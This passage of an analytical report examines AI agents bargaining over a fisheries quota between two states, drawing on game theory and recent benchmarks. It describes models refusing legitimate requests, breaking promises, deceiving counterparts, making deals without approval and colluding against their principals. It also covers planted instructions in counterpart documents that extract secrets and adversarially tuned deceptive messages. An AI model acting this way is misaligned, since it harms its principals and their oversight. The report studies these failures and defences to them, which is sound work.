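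An agent can also make a commitment believable. If a company's board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent. Schelling says that the agent's instructions must be hard to change and that the other side must be able to see them. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls continually seeing this idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan.

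The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed a business version in 1987. Two firms choose how much to produce. If one firm's owner visibly pays the manager partly for sales, the manager will produce more than profit alone would justify, and the rival will cut back. In the textbook case with straight-line demand, the best such contract raises the owner's profit by an eighth. But the rival owner can do the same, and when both do, each firm earns 28 percent less than if neither had.

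Secret instructions don't work this way. If B can't see A's mandate, its contents can't change B's behavior. A's best instruction to its agent is then to respond as well as possible to what B is likely to do, which is how the ministry would have bargained anyway. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proves that secret contracts leave the outcome unchanged if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating an agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit it.

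An AI agent draws no salary, but something similar could happen. State A runs the program that blocks offers below its floor as a safety measure. If State B knows that careful ministries do this, the program also makes A's agent harder to pressure, although B doesn't know where the floor is.

The more serious weakness is that the agent's mandate is easy to rewrite. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could look for the third party to the buyer's bet and pay for the buyer's release. With an AI agent, B doesn't have to look for anyone, because the ministry that set the limit can also remove it. A could give up that power, for example by splitting the password between the ministry, parliament and a neutral state. But if the mandate expires regularly to keep up with politics at home, B can hope for a softer one each time it expires. A can't make the mandate very hard to change and also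 have it quickly follow a change in parliament, and for most treaties it should probably prefer a mandate that follows parliament.

### Programs that read each other's code

One advantage of software over a human envoy is that its owner can show its instructions to the other side. In theory this allows promises that people can't make. Suppose A and B each let a program make a single decision about whether to keep to the quota or overfish. If both keep to it, each gains 7.5 thousand tonnes. If both overfish, each gains 3. If only one overfishes, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. Each side gains more by overfishing whatever the other does, so ordinary players who decide once will both overfish.

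Now let each program read the other's code before it decides:

1. A submits a program with one rule: "If B's code is identical to mine, keep to the quota. Otherwise, overfish."
2. B submits the same program. The codes match, so both states keep to the quota and gain 7.5.
3. If B submits anything else, A's program overfishes, and B gains 3 at most.
4. A is in the same position, so neither state can do better by changing its program.

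The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. The version above is fragile, because one extra space in B's code would end the cooperation. A's program could instead run a copy of B's program to see what it does and then do the same. But B's program may be running a copy of A's, which runs a copy of B's, and so on without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that each program keep to the quota with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise simulate the other program. The chain then stops after about 100 steps on average.

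Conditional commitments, in which each side binds itself to do something only if the other has bound itself too, can make many different deals stable, so the two sides still have to bargain over which one to adopt. A could submit a program that cooperates only if A's share is 58, and B could submit one that cooperates only if A's share is 47. Reading each other's code won't tell them which share to choose.

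Language models fit this theory badly. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its parameters, and it may answer the same message differently on different days. B could test a copy of A's agent, but could then also use it to rehearse the whole negotiation. A more practical design would let the model bargain but put the commitment in a short conventional program that checks every message before it is sent. B's engineers could read that program in an afternoon.

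### What it would take to prove a mandate

Suppose A wants B to believe that its agent can't accept less than 55 before Friday. A has to prove four things:

1. The program B read is the one that is running. A chip in A's server could sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which B would compare with its own copy. B then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.
2. The program really controls the result. A sentence in the model's instructions is weak proof, since another sentence may override it.
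3. A can't replace the program before Friday. Someone outside the ministry has to hold the key.
4. A has no other way to make a deal.

The last is the hardest, because A's minister can always phone B's minister and offer 50, and no chip can prevent that. A can only discourage the call, for instance by having the minister announce the limit of 55 in public, which puts the minister's reputation at stake. Schelling points out that a pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final result. The software might help by providing a public record that A's agent held to 55 until somebody bypassed it.

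Even a perfect proof can leave A worse off. If A proves that its agent will accept 45 and nothing lower, B can offer 45, and A loses the 7.5 thousand tonnes it would have gained from an even split. Proving a floor of 55 instead could win A more, but, as with a strict parliament, there is no deal if B can't go that high. A couldn't then lower the floor before Friday, because it has proved that the floor is fixed until then.

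States faced this dilemma long before software. Fearon describes how, before Japan's war with Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew their forces were better than the Russians believed. Announcing this would have achieved nothing, since the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

Revealing a true limit does make sense in one situation. If B's prime minister is about to promise voters that A will never get more than 44, A should first prove that its floor is 45. A will probably gain very little from the resulting treaty, but once the prime minister has made that promise, there might be no treaty at all.

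Otherwise A should prove how its agent behaves and keep the numbers private. For example, it could show B that every offer stays open for 48 hours, or that the agent can attach only catch records that A's statistics office has signed. B can rely on both without learning anything about A's floor.

### When both sides commit

B can bind its agent too. Suppose each government must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to send a flexible agent or a committed one. A's committed agent accepts only 58 or more, and B's accepts only 47 or less. Two flexible agents settle at 52.5, and a flexible agent gives in to a committed one. The table shows each state's gain over its limit in thousands of tonnes, with A's first.

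| | B stays flexible | B commits to 47 or less |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 7.5, 7.5 | 2, 13 |
| A commits to 58 or more | 13, 2 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to stay flexible, A should commit and gain 13. If A expects B to commit, A should stay flexible and save the last 2. So there are two stable outcomes in which one state commits and the other gives way, and each state prefers the one in which it commits.

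In a third equilibrium, both states choose at random whether to commit. Let q be the probability that B commits. A then gains 13(1 − q) on average by committing and 7.5(1 − q) + 2q by staying flexible. The two are equal when q is 11/15, or about 73 percent, and the same holds for B. The talks fail when both states commit, which happens with probability (11/15)², or about 54 percent of the time. Each state expects to gain about 3.5 thousand tonnes, less than half of what each would get if both stayed flexible.

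*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) finds a similar pattern when binding commitments are easy to make and never fail. There are three possible outcomes: the first side takes the entire surplus, the second side takes it, or conflict is highly likely. Software could well make commitments this easy.

Making commitments easier to abandon doesn't necessarily remove the risk of disagreement. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises an earlier model by Vincent Crawford in which each side privately knows how much it would lose by backing down. Even when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

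Smaller demands help much more. If A's committed agent insists on only 54 and B's on 51, committing against a flexible agent gains 9 thousand tonnes, and giving in still gains 6. In the random equilibrium, each state then commits 20 percent of the time, the talks fail 4 percent of the time, and each state expects to gain 7.2. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) gives another reason for restraint. In its model, the strength of a commitment comes from the penalty for conceding, which depends on what both sides demand. By asking for less, A reduces B's penalty for conceding and so weakens B's commitment.

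Speed makes the problem worse. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where a signed offer is final. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, no sale is possible. A person who can't receive letters has an advantage if the other knows it, because nothing can deter that person from signing. An AI agent could do the equivalent by registering a binding commitment before it opens any messages. If both governments had their agents do this, the commitments could make a treaty impossible in the first second of the talks.

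A and B could ban such commitments in the framework agreement that sets the rules for their agents, or let them lapse after two days. They could also use a conditional commitment, in which A's program would stay flexible as long as B's did but refuse every deal if B's committed. B would then gain nothing by committing, instead of 13 thousand tonnes. But if B commits anyway, A would lose its last 2 thousand tonnes by refusing, and A's ministry will want to rewrite the program. The scheme therefore works only if B believes that the ministry can't rewrite it.

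If only one side has committed, the other can still help it retreat. Schelling recommends finding a reinterpretation that lets an opponent concede without appearing to. Suppose A has promised to accept only "a treaty worth 58". B could offer 55 thousand tonnes of fish and the yearly review clause, which is worth the equivalent of 3 thousand tonnes to each state. A would keep its word, and B would give up 3 thousand tonnes less fish than if it had offered the full 58 thousand.

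### Threats that carry themselves out

State A might threaten to close its ports to state B's boats if B overfishes. Closing them would hurt A's own dockworkers and fish processors, so once B has overfished, A may prefer to do nothing. B knows this and may therefore doubt the threat. Schelling's solution is for A to bind itself in advance, because B is less likely to overfish if the ports are certain to close.

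An agent with control over port permits could make it nearly certain that A carries out this threat. But it would act on reports that may be wrong. If satellites falsely report overfishing in one season out of twenty, the agent will close the ports about once every twenty years even if B never cheats. An official could check the evidence first, but then B would again have some doubt about whether A will act. A reasonable compromise is to automate only penalties that are small and easy to reverse, such as a two-day suspension of new permits, and let the minister decide whether to close the ports.

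A narrow mandate partly protects A against B's threats. In Schelling's example, negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars are hard to threaten with a tariff on something else, because they have no instructions that let them respond. A's agent could be equally unable to respond to threats on other issues if it had authority only over the quota. B would then have to threaten a diplomat instead, and might prefer not to do so that openly.

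### Do language models keep their promises?

Meta's Cicero (2022) is the best-known early case. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program and played the board game Diplomacy at about human level. The planner chose moves, and the language model wrote messages to match. But the planner could change the moves before they were due, so a message that matched Cicero's plan when sent could be false by the time the players moved. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication.

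Duffy and colleagues built software that lets general-purpose models play the full game without special training. To measure reliability, they examined eight games from each of four models, with the model always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another judged whether France's next moves kept them. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| | To stay neutral | To defend or not attack | To attack jointly | To support a unit |
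|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

On average, Gemini broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi 51.2 percent. Duffy and colleagues think the models kept the least demanding promises and broke the most restrictive ones. Incompetence may explain part of the pattern, because general-purpose models often get support orders wrong in Diplomacy and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judge was only moderately reliable, agreeing with repeat runs on 84 percent of a sample of messages. The game also rewards betrayal, and newer models have since overtaken all four, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do in talks over fish.

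In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested standard ideas from international relations in a simpler game. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Four models played 320 games in all.

| | Games that ended in war |
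|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with non-binding messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that the game lasts ten periods | 100% |

Messages seem to have helped, but probably not because the agents believed each other's promises. Agents could not read a message until the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in the message games began in the first period. Almost all of the difference therefore arose before either agent had read a message. The prospect of talking apparently made some agents more willing to wait.

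Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. Anthropic's Sonnet never went to war in the two-agent games of unknown length, with or without messages, but all of its games ended in war once it knew there were ten periods. Several agents reasoned backwards that attacking makes sense in the last period, so it makes sense in the one before, and so on to the first. As a precaution, A and B could let their quota treaty renew automatically instead of giving it a final season. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the results generalise to states, but the theory behind the effect of a known ending is much older than language models.

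*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) also found that communication made agents steadier. Four small open-weight models played 19,200 ten-round matches of four classic games, with a one-sentence message before each round in half of the matches. Messages reduced how often agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8 percent to 18.9 percent, and agents also earned more. Most of the drop in switching came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which alternated mechanically in almost every round without messages. The other two models changed much less.

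An agent can be steady without keeping its promises, however. One that promised to cooperate in every round and betrayed its partner each time would score as perfectly steady. B could plan for that agent's behavior but couldn't trust its promises.

All three experiments leave out the kind of promise that matters most in diplomacy, one that someone other than the negotiating agent has to carry out. In a fisheries treaty, A's inspectors, captains and courts have to carry out what A's agent promises, so B could learn nothing about next summer's catch from the agent's perfect record in the game Diplomacy. The agent's own reliability matters for promises it can keep during the talks, such as "if you move to 50, I will move to 55" or "this offer stays open until noon". The ministry can count how often a candidate agent breaks such promises in practice talks. It can also use the short program that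 checks outgoing messages to hold the agent to them.

### Whether the agent should bluff

People use the word "bluff" for very different things. A's agent might ask for 58 when it would take 50, or refuse to say what it would take, and neither involves a false statement. It might claim that parliament will reject anything below 55 when the ministry's count puts the limit at 45. That is a lie about a limit, which diplomats tell often and expect from one another. Or it might cite a catch survey that doesn't exist, which is a lie about a fact and could give B grounds to contest the treaty.

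Developers train some models to avoid deceiving people, and such a model may refuse to make the claim about parliament or make it unconvincingly. Other models will lie when told to. Duffy and colleagues had models try six ways of winning over hostile players in the game Diplomacy. Lying worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though all the hostile players ran on the same small model. None of these experiments shows whether a model that is honest with its own user will deceive a counterpart on that user's behalf, so a ministry that wants to know has to test for it.

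The case for letting the agent lie about A's limits is that B's diplomats will lie about theirs. A lie that B believes has the same effect as a parliament that really is that strict. It can win A better terms, or end the talks if B can't go that high. But A and B negotiate every year, so once B has caught the agent lying about parliament, it won't believe the next warning, even when A's parliament really will reject 49.

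Schelling observes that an enforceable penalty for lying can help a negotiator who wants to prove something true, because it makes the evidence more convincing. Reliable honesty training might help A's agent in the same way, if B could verify it. But the training would also make the agent's silences more revealing, so the agent would need a rule never to discuss limits, even when the truth would help.

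Schelling also advises a buyer who wants the seller to believe his limit is $16,000 to "make it true". A's ministry can do this more easily than most. It can withdraw the agent's authority to accept less than 55 until Friday, and the agent can then say so truthfully. If B asks whether the ministry could restore that authority, the agent should say yes or decline to answer, and B will have to judge what the ministry is likely to do. This commitment is weaker than a lie that B believes, but it doesn't fail if B learns the truth.

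On balance, A should let its agent open high, hold firm and keep quiet, but forbid it to invent facts, limits or promises. B is also more likely to discover a lie told by an agent than one told by a human negotiator. Unlike a diplomat's exaggeration over dinner, an agent's lie is recorded in a dated log, alongside the mandate that contradicts it.

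## Keeping the state's reservation value secret

An agent that never lies about A's floor can still reveal it. If B learns that the floor is 45,000 tonnes and can hold out for it, A gets 45,000 tonnes instead of the 52,500 it would get from an even split. Parliament would still ratify the treaty, so A's officials would have no reason to suspect a leak. B might learn the floor by asking the agent, tricking it, studying its offers or practising on a copy of it.

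### What the secret is worth

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent loses by revealing its client's limit. Agents negotiated refunds, medical bills and private sales for a simulated client, against a counterpart that follows fixed rules. If an agent states its client's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that and won't move. A simple scripted agent won 70 percent of the available surplus on average when it kept the limit secret, but nothing when it added one sentence stating it.

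The fall to zero follows from the counterpart's rules, which Liu deliberately made harsher than the behavior of current AI counterparts. Liu cites *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which bargaining models that were told the other side's limit often failed to exploit it.

Knowing the other side's priorities doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. These agents described those priorities accurately in their reasoning but often made concessions without getting much in return. When only the seller had a list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one.

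But A shouldn't assume B will fail to exploit what it learns. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of ten newer models bargain over a single price, in some runs with both sides knowing both limits. When the rules allowed only one offer, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 percent of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4 percent if they had to respond to it. When there was time for counteroffers, several models divided the gain much more evenly, but Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7 percent. A leaked floor would therefore hurt A most if B made a final offer just before a deadline.

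### What the agent writes

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) sort the ways an agent can fail its principal into six types. Their test, PrincipalBench, has 75 scenarios, and in most of them another language model presses the agent for information or concessions. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The examples below apply the six types to A's talks.

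| Failure | What A's agent might do |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Answer "45" when B asks for A's minimum |
| Capitulation | Drop from 55 to 48 because B threatens to leave |
| Posture | Mention that A's minister is in a hurry |
| Authoring | Put A's fallback position in a draft that goes to B |
| Moderation | Repeat what a fishing port said in confidence |
| Sanity | Refuse to summarise the ministry's own notes for the ministry |

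Weaker models very often disclose the limit directly. The 17 open-weight models in Liu's test told the counterpart their client's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed the limit more often than they broke it. One agent revealed it by threatening a formal complaint unless the company paid at least $145, and the deal closed at exactly $145. Liu tested models of up to 120 billion parameters and gave them little or no time to reason, so stronger models may well do better.

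An agent can also weaken A's position without mentioning a number. If it tells B that the minister hopes to sign before the election, B can guess that A will make concessions to finish quickly. Hints like this made up most of the leakage in Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues' *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of 200 negotiations among three to seven agents over matters such as budgets and admissions. In one, a power commissioner was secretly under pressure to supply a new data centre. The agent playing the commissioner told another party that "urgent pressures" ruled out delay.

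| Share of private information leaked | No instruction about secrecy | Told what to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Telling the agents what to keep secret only partly prevented leaks. Even with this instruction, GPT-5 leaked a quarter of its private information, four-fifths of it through hints. GPT-5 also judged what had leaked, and newer versions of all five tested models now exist.

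Agents that leaked more also tended to satisfy more of their task's requirements. This is partly because Juneja and colleagues designed every task to be solvable if all the private facts were known. But diplomats face the same problem. B can't offer observers in exchange for fish unless it learns that A values observers. A's agent therefore has to be open about what A wants while hiding how little A would accept, and an instruction to "keep our position confidential" doesn't distinguish between the two.

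Leaks in drafts are easy to miss because the conversation with B shows no sign of them. In Li and Shi's example, a seller asks the agent to write an advertisement for a car, and the agent writes in it that she would accept her secret minimum. A's agent might do the same in a cover letter to B if it has just written a note to the ports explaining why 48 would be acceptable. The ministry can prevent this by having a separate copy of the model write everything that goes to B, using a file that omits the floor.

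### Agents that refuse too much

A ministry could choose the model that leaks least, but that model may be useless because it refuses legitimate requests. PrincipalBench tested 13 models, most of which fell into two groups. Nine failed in less than a fifth of runs, with a mixture of leaks and needless refusals. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in more than half, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests. GLM-4.6's failure rate was between those of the two groups.

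The contrast was sharper on 24 scenarios that Li and Shi wrote after tuning their methods. The better group leaked in 18 percent of runs and wrongly refused in 9 percent. The refusing group leaked in 1 percent but wrongly refused in 82 percent. An agent like that would keep A's floor secret, but it might also refuse to tell A's own minister what the floor is.

Li and Shi wrote seven rules to make agents more loyal. The rules tell the agent to treat the counterpart as a stranger whose urgency is a tactic, to refuse without listing what it is withholding, and never to make an offer exactly at the limit. In one set of runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25 to 12 percent, but they made no clear difference across the nine better models and worsened the results of the refusing ones. When Liu gave similar rules to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, it committed fewer breaches but reached agreement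 in only 26 percent of negotiations, down from 59 percent.

Labelling each message with its sender was a simpler change and worked better. Under the rules, agents sometimes mistook their own principal for the counterpart and refused to help. In 12 scenarios that tested for this, it happened nine times before Li and Shi added the labels and three times after.

Li and Shi also tried several kinds of training and found that each reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. They argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, but their evidence shows only that these methods failed, mostly on small models. Liu's scripted agent disclosed nothing and still handled 92 percent of its scenarios correctly. Liu knew how the scenarios were built when writing the agent, but the result still suggests that the trade-off comes from how developers train language models rather than from negotiation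 itself.

An agent's behavior can also change when a supplier updates its model. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's account that training Claude Opus 4.7 to resist hostile agents "inadvertently contributed" to dishonest behavior. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals.

### Instructions planted by the other side

A's agent has to read B's messages and drafts, and it may mistake a sentence in them for an order. B could hide a line in an annex telling any AI system that reads it to attach its own instructions "for verification".

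Agents in Liu's test obeyed planted instructions in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained them. One agent disclosed its client's passport number and home address in response to a planted message disguised as an automated compliance check. Planted instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterpart. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect, which suggests that a model can resist pressure but still be easily manipulated by planted instructions.

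A's software can strip hidden text from B's files and mark the rest as outside material, but a model may still obey instructions in it. A more dependable arrangement uses two copies of the model. One reads B's documents, knows no secrets and produces a plain list of terms, such as "48 thousand tonnes, 30 percent coverage, yearly review". The other sees only the list and decides how to reply, so it misses any clues to B's limit in B's wording or tone. Agents in TERMS-Bench are instructed to look for such clues in the counterpart's language as well as its prices.

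### What the pattern of offers reveals

Suppose A's agent says nothing careless but offers 65, then 60, 55 and 50. B's analysts will probably guess that A is heading for 45.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studies how much offers alone give away and how random changes could hide it. The negotiator in the study is a buyer with a secret budget, and its offers follow this rule:

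offer in round t = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^α

T is the number of rounds, and the buyer concedes early if α is below 1 and late if it is above 1. With an opening of 65, a limit of 45, four rounds and α equal to 1, the buyer offers 60, 55, 50 and 45. If B knows the rule and the number of rounds, it can calculate the limit of 45 from just the first two offers, 60 and 55.

Rani's remedy is to add a random amount to each offer. The typical size of that amount, its standard deviation, shrinks as the talks go on:

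noise in round t = peak × (1 − t/T)^β

If A used a peak of 4 thousand tonnes and β equal to 1, the noise in the four rounds would be 3, 2, 1 and 0 thousand tonnes. The offers are therefore least reliable as clues to A's limit at the start and most precise when a deal is near. If an offer goes past the limit, a final check moves it back to the limit.

Rani adapts differential privacy, a standard from statistics. The definition compares two floors that differ by at most a set amount Δ, such as 45 and 46. For any set of offer sequences B might see, the probability under one floor must be at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, what B sees can be only about 11 percent more likely under one floor than under the other, so B learns almost nothing, but if ε is 5, it can be 148 times as likely. Each round adds Δ divided by that round's noise to the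 total ε.

To test the method, Rani generated 3,000 artificial negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of program to guess the budget from the offers. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300 of the true budget, which is 5 percent of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10 percent of the time.

| Correct guesses of the limit | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
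|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 81.7% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| With noise | 38.5% | 40.2% | 32.5% |

This is a large drop, but there are several reasons to expect less protection in real talks.

The programs learned to recognise a formula from data that the same formula had produced. Without noise, that formula concedes all the way to the state's reservation value, so the last offer in a long enough negotiation equals that value. An agent that stopped at 50 would leak less, even without noise.

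The programs had also trained only on offers without noise. Rani therefore tested a neural network that adapted to the noise, which was correct 34.1 percent of the time, only 1.6 points better than before. But both tree-based programs did better without adapting, so the test is weak evidence of what a determined B could achieve. B could also make offers designed to provoke a revealing answer, which Rani's passive observer never does, and combine what it learns over several years of talks.

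The formal guarantee is very weak. The tested version had three rounds, a peak noise of 0.25, a minimum noise of 0.05 and a Δ of 1. With these values, the paper's formula gives a total ε of more than 28, which allows an offer sequence to be over a trillion times as likely under one limit as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total can be large and relies instead on the measured fall in accuracy.

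The final check can also reveal A's real limit. Suppose noise turns an offer of 46 into 44, and the check raises it to 45, A's real limit. Over several rounds or years, B will see offers bunch at 45 and never go below it. Rani's proof avoids this by assuming that the check uses a public limit looser than the real one, but the experiments used the real one. If A's public limit were 40, for example, the agent could offer 43, which A's parliament would reject. A could choose a stricter public limit, such as 50, but the agent would then miss any deal below 50.

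### Practising on a copy

If B can rent the model A uses, B can practise against it thousands of times before the talks. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this might help. Two players divided 100 points, and each had costs of 30, which left 40 to share. A program tried many sets of instructions for one player against an unchanging opponent and kept the ones that earned most.

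Before this search, the player earned between 20 and 22 points, about an even split. Afterwards, it earned between 39 and 65, depending on which of six models it faced. All six opponents lost points on average, although they would have lost none by refusing to deal. The winning messages mostly contained false claims about the rules, false urgency and invented constraints, many of which an ordinary security test would classify as harmless.

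Wang and colleagues then had each losing model summarise its worst failures in short notes, which they added to its instructions. Against the same player, the models earned between 1.6 and 9.3 points, so they no longer made a loss but still got less than half of an even share. A program that blocks offers below the floor would also have prevented the losses, but it would not have brought A any closer to an even split.

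B could also use the copy to find A's floor. It could give the copy a floor of 45, then 48, then 50, and see which one produces offers that match those A's agent made. B wouldn't know the rest of A's mandate (unless the supplier kept logs and handed them over), but yearly talks would give it a growing record to work from. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that does something similar in repeated negotiations. It consults a second model that plays the opponent based on the history of the talks.

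A should freeze its model to keep its own tests valid, but doing so also keeps B's practice valid. A can still keep the mandate's wording secret, and it can change the agent's concession plan every year as long as it tests each new plan.

### What each defence costs

A can most easily protect its floor by not telling the agent what it is. Suppose the floor is 45 but the ministry tells the agent it is 50. If B's limit is 60 and the agent reveals its number, B may hold out for 50, which is 5 thousand tonnes better for A than 45. But if B's limit is 48, the agent will walk away even though both parliaments would have ratified anything from 45 to 48. An even split at 46.5 would have been 6.5 thousand tonnes above the ministry's own limit of 40. The ministry would conclude that no deal was possible and might never learn otherwise.

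The remedy is to end the agent's authority at 50 and have a diplomat who knows the real floor continue the talks below that. This takes up officials' time only in years when the talks get that far, so for a yearly quota it probably gives the most protection for the effort of all these defences.

Consulting the government about offers near the limit has a similar drawback, but agents don't always ask. In Liu's test, the agent made a deal it should have cleared with its client first, or shared a protected document without permission, in between 2 and 23 percent of negotiations. A program that blocked such steps removed nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it couldn't prevent disclosure in the agent's messages, which it didn't read.

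The delay while the agent asks for approval can also reveal information. If it answers offers of 52 and 50 within seconds and then takes three hours over 47, B learns that something changes between 50 and 47. A can prevent this by sending every reply at nine the next morning, whether or not anyone needed to approve it. Talks that might have finished in an afternoon will then take a week or two, which hardly matters for a yearly quota but could be disastrous for a ceasefire.

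In Rani's simulations, random offers reduced the share of talks that succeeded from 97.0 to 90.4 percent and made talks about 43 percent longer. The buyer also paid more, by the equivalent of $90 on a budget of $5,000. Rani reports this as a slight improvement in "Nash surplus", from 0.890 to 0.908, but that measure is the final price divided by the buyer's budget.

Diplomats would also object that noise can make an offer of 57 follow one of 55, and B may take the withdrawal of the lower offer as bad faith. TERMS-Bench doesn't allow buyers to lower an offer once they have made it. A could hide its floor more simply by fixing a schedule of offers in advance, such as 60, 57, 55 and 54, and using it whatever the floor is that year, so that the offers reveal nothing about the floor. If B refuses 54, a diplomat takes over. No defence of this kind helps much if members of A's parliament tell a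 newspaper that they will reject anything below 45.

A and B could also ask a trusted verifier whether a deal is possible. Each would privately submit its limit and learn only "yes" or "no". *Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) proposes such a check for organisations that want to pool data but might otherwise never start talking, because preparation is expensive and neither wants to reveal its price. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, describe a cryptographic verifier that compares encrypted limits in about an eighth of a second. They report an 8 percent rise in the success rate, because talks that could not have produced a deal never began.

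Erdogan and colleagues compared models that knew only that a deal was possible with models that knew both sides' limits. An even split scored 1, and failure to agree scored 0. The table shows average scores for three of the ten models when they could exchange up to six messages.

| | Knew only that a deal was possible | Knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
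| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Seven of the ten models did better when they knew both limits, so secrecy isn't always good for the two sides together. But Grok's result should worry a ministry. When its copies knew both limits, they always agreed, usually on very lopsided terms. A single deal with a score of 0.17 would give A about 14.3 of the 15 thousand tonnes and B about 0.7. When the copies knew only that a deal was possible, their agreements were nearly even, but a fifth of their talks still failed.

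The effect of a "no" is unknown because Erdogan and colleagues left out every case in which no deal was possible. States might give up too early after a "no", even though adding observers or port access could have made a deal possible.

The check also works only if both sides submit their real limits. If B could repeat the check with different numbers, it could find A's floor to the nearest thousand tonnes in about five tries. A and B should therefore allow only one check a year and agree that a "no" ends the talks. B could still submit a false limit of 50, but it would risk losing a treaty it wanted.

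A mediator that knows both limits could go further and propose the terms. In a trading game where Erdogan and colleagues tried this, a mediating model with exact information achieved close to the largest possible joint gain. But a mediator that always proposed the even split would reveal each side's limit to the other. If it proposed 52.5, B, whose own limit is 60, could work out that A's floor was 45, because 52.5 is halfway between them. This year's treaty would be fair to A, but B would know A's floor when next year's talks began.

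## Preventing the two agents from colluding against their governments

If A's agent leaks the least A would accept, B gains what A loses, but collusion between the two agents hurts both governments. Neither government then sees the other doing suspiciously well, so neither has much reason to ask questions.

### Telling collusion from cooperation

Agents have to cooperate to produce a good treaty. If they work out a trade that neither government had considered, such as fishing rights for observers, both states gain, even if nobody else reads the agents' messages. Secrecy and friendliness are therefore poor signs of collusion.

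A better test is whether both governments, if they knew everything relevant, would prefer another deal that was available, meaning one that both states could ratify. Here are three possible fisheries treaties without observers, with their value to each state in thousands of tonnes:

| A's share | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5, with the yearly review clause | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| 52.5, without the clause | 52.5 | 47.5 |
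| 47, with the clause | 50 | 56 |

Both governments would rather have 52.5 with the clause than without it, so a treaty at 52.5 that omits the clause fails the test. A would also like to replace the treaty at 47, but B wouldn't, because any extra fish for A would come from B's share. If A's agent settled at 47, it only favoured B. It may have given in to pressure, which Li and Shi call capitulation, or B may have paid someone to rewrite the agent's instructions, which the law on corrupting a representative may not cover. Either way, B has no grounds for complaint, and A has to repair its agent.

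A treaty can fail the test without collusion, because two weak agents might have forgotten the clause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* separates miscoordination, where agents with shared goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, where they cooperate in a way that is undesirable. The treaty might look the same in both cases. The remedies differ, though, because a more capable model would be less likely to forget the clause but might be better at colluding.

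Human negotiators also develop a shared interest in reaching a deal. After months of talks, both delegations want to go home with a treaty, and they may agree to leave a hard question to a committee that never meets. Diplomats are under some restraint because they may have to defend the treaty for years afterwards to the people it affects, such as fishing communities. An AI agent lacks this restraint because it has no career to protect.

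### How the review clause disappears

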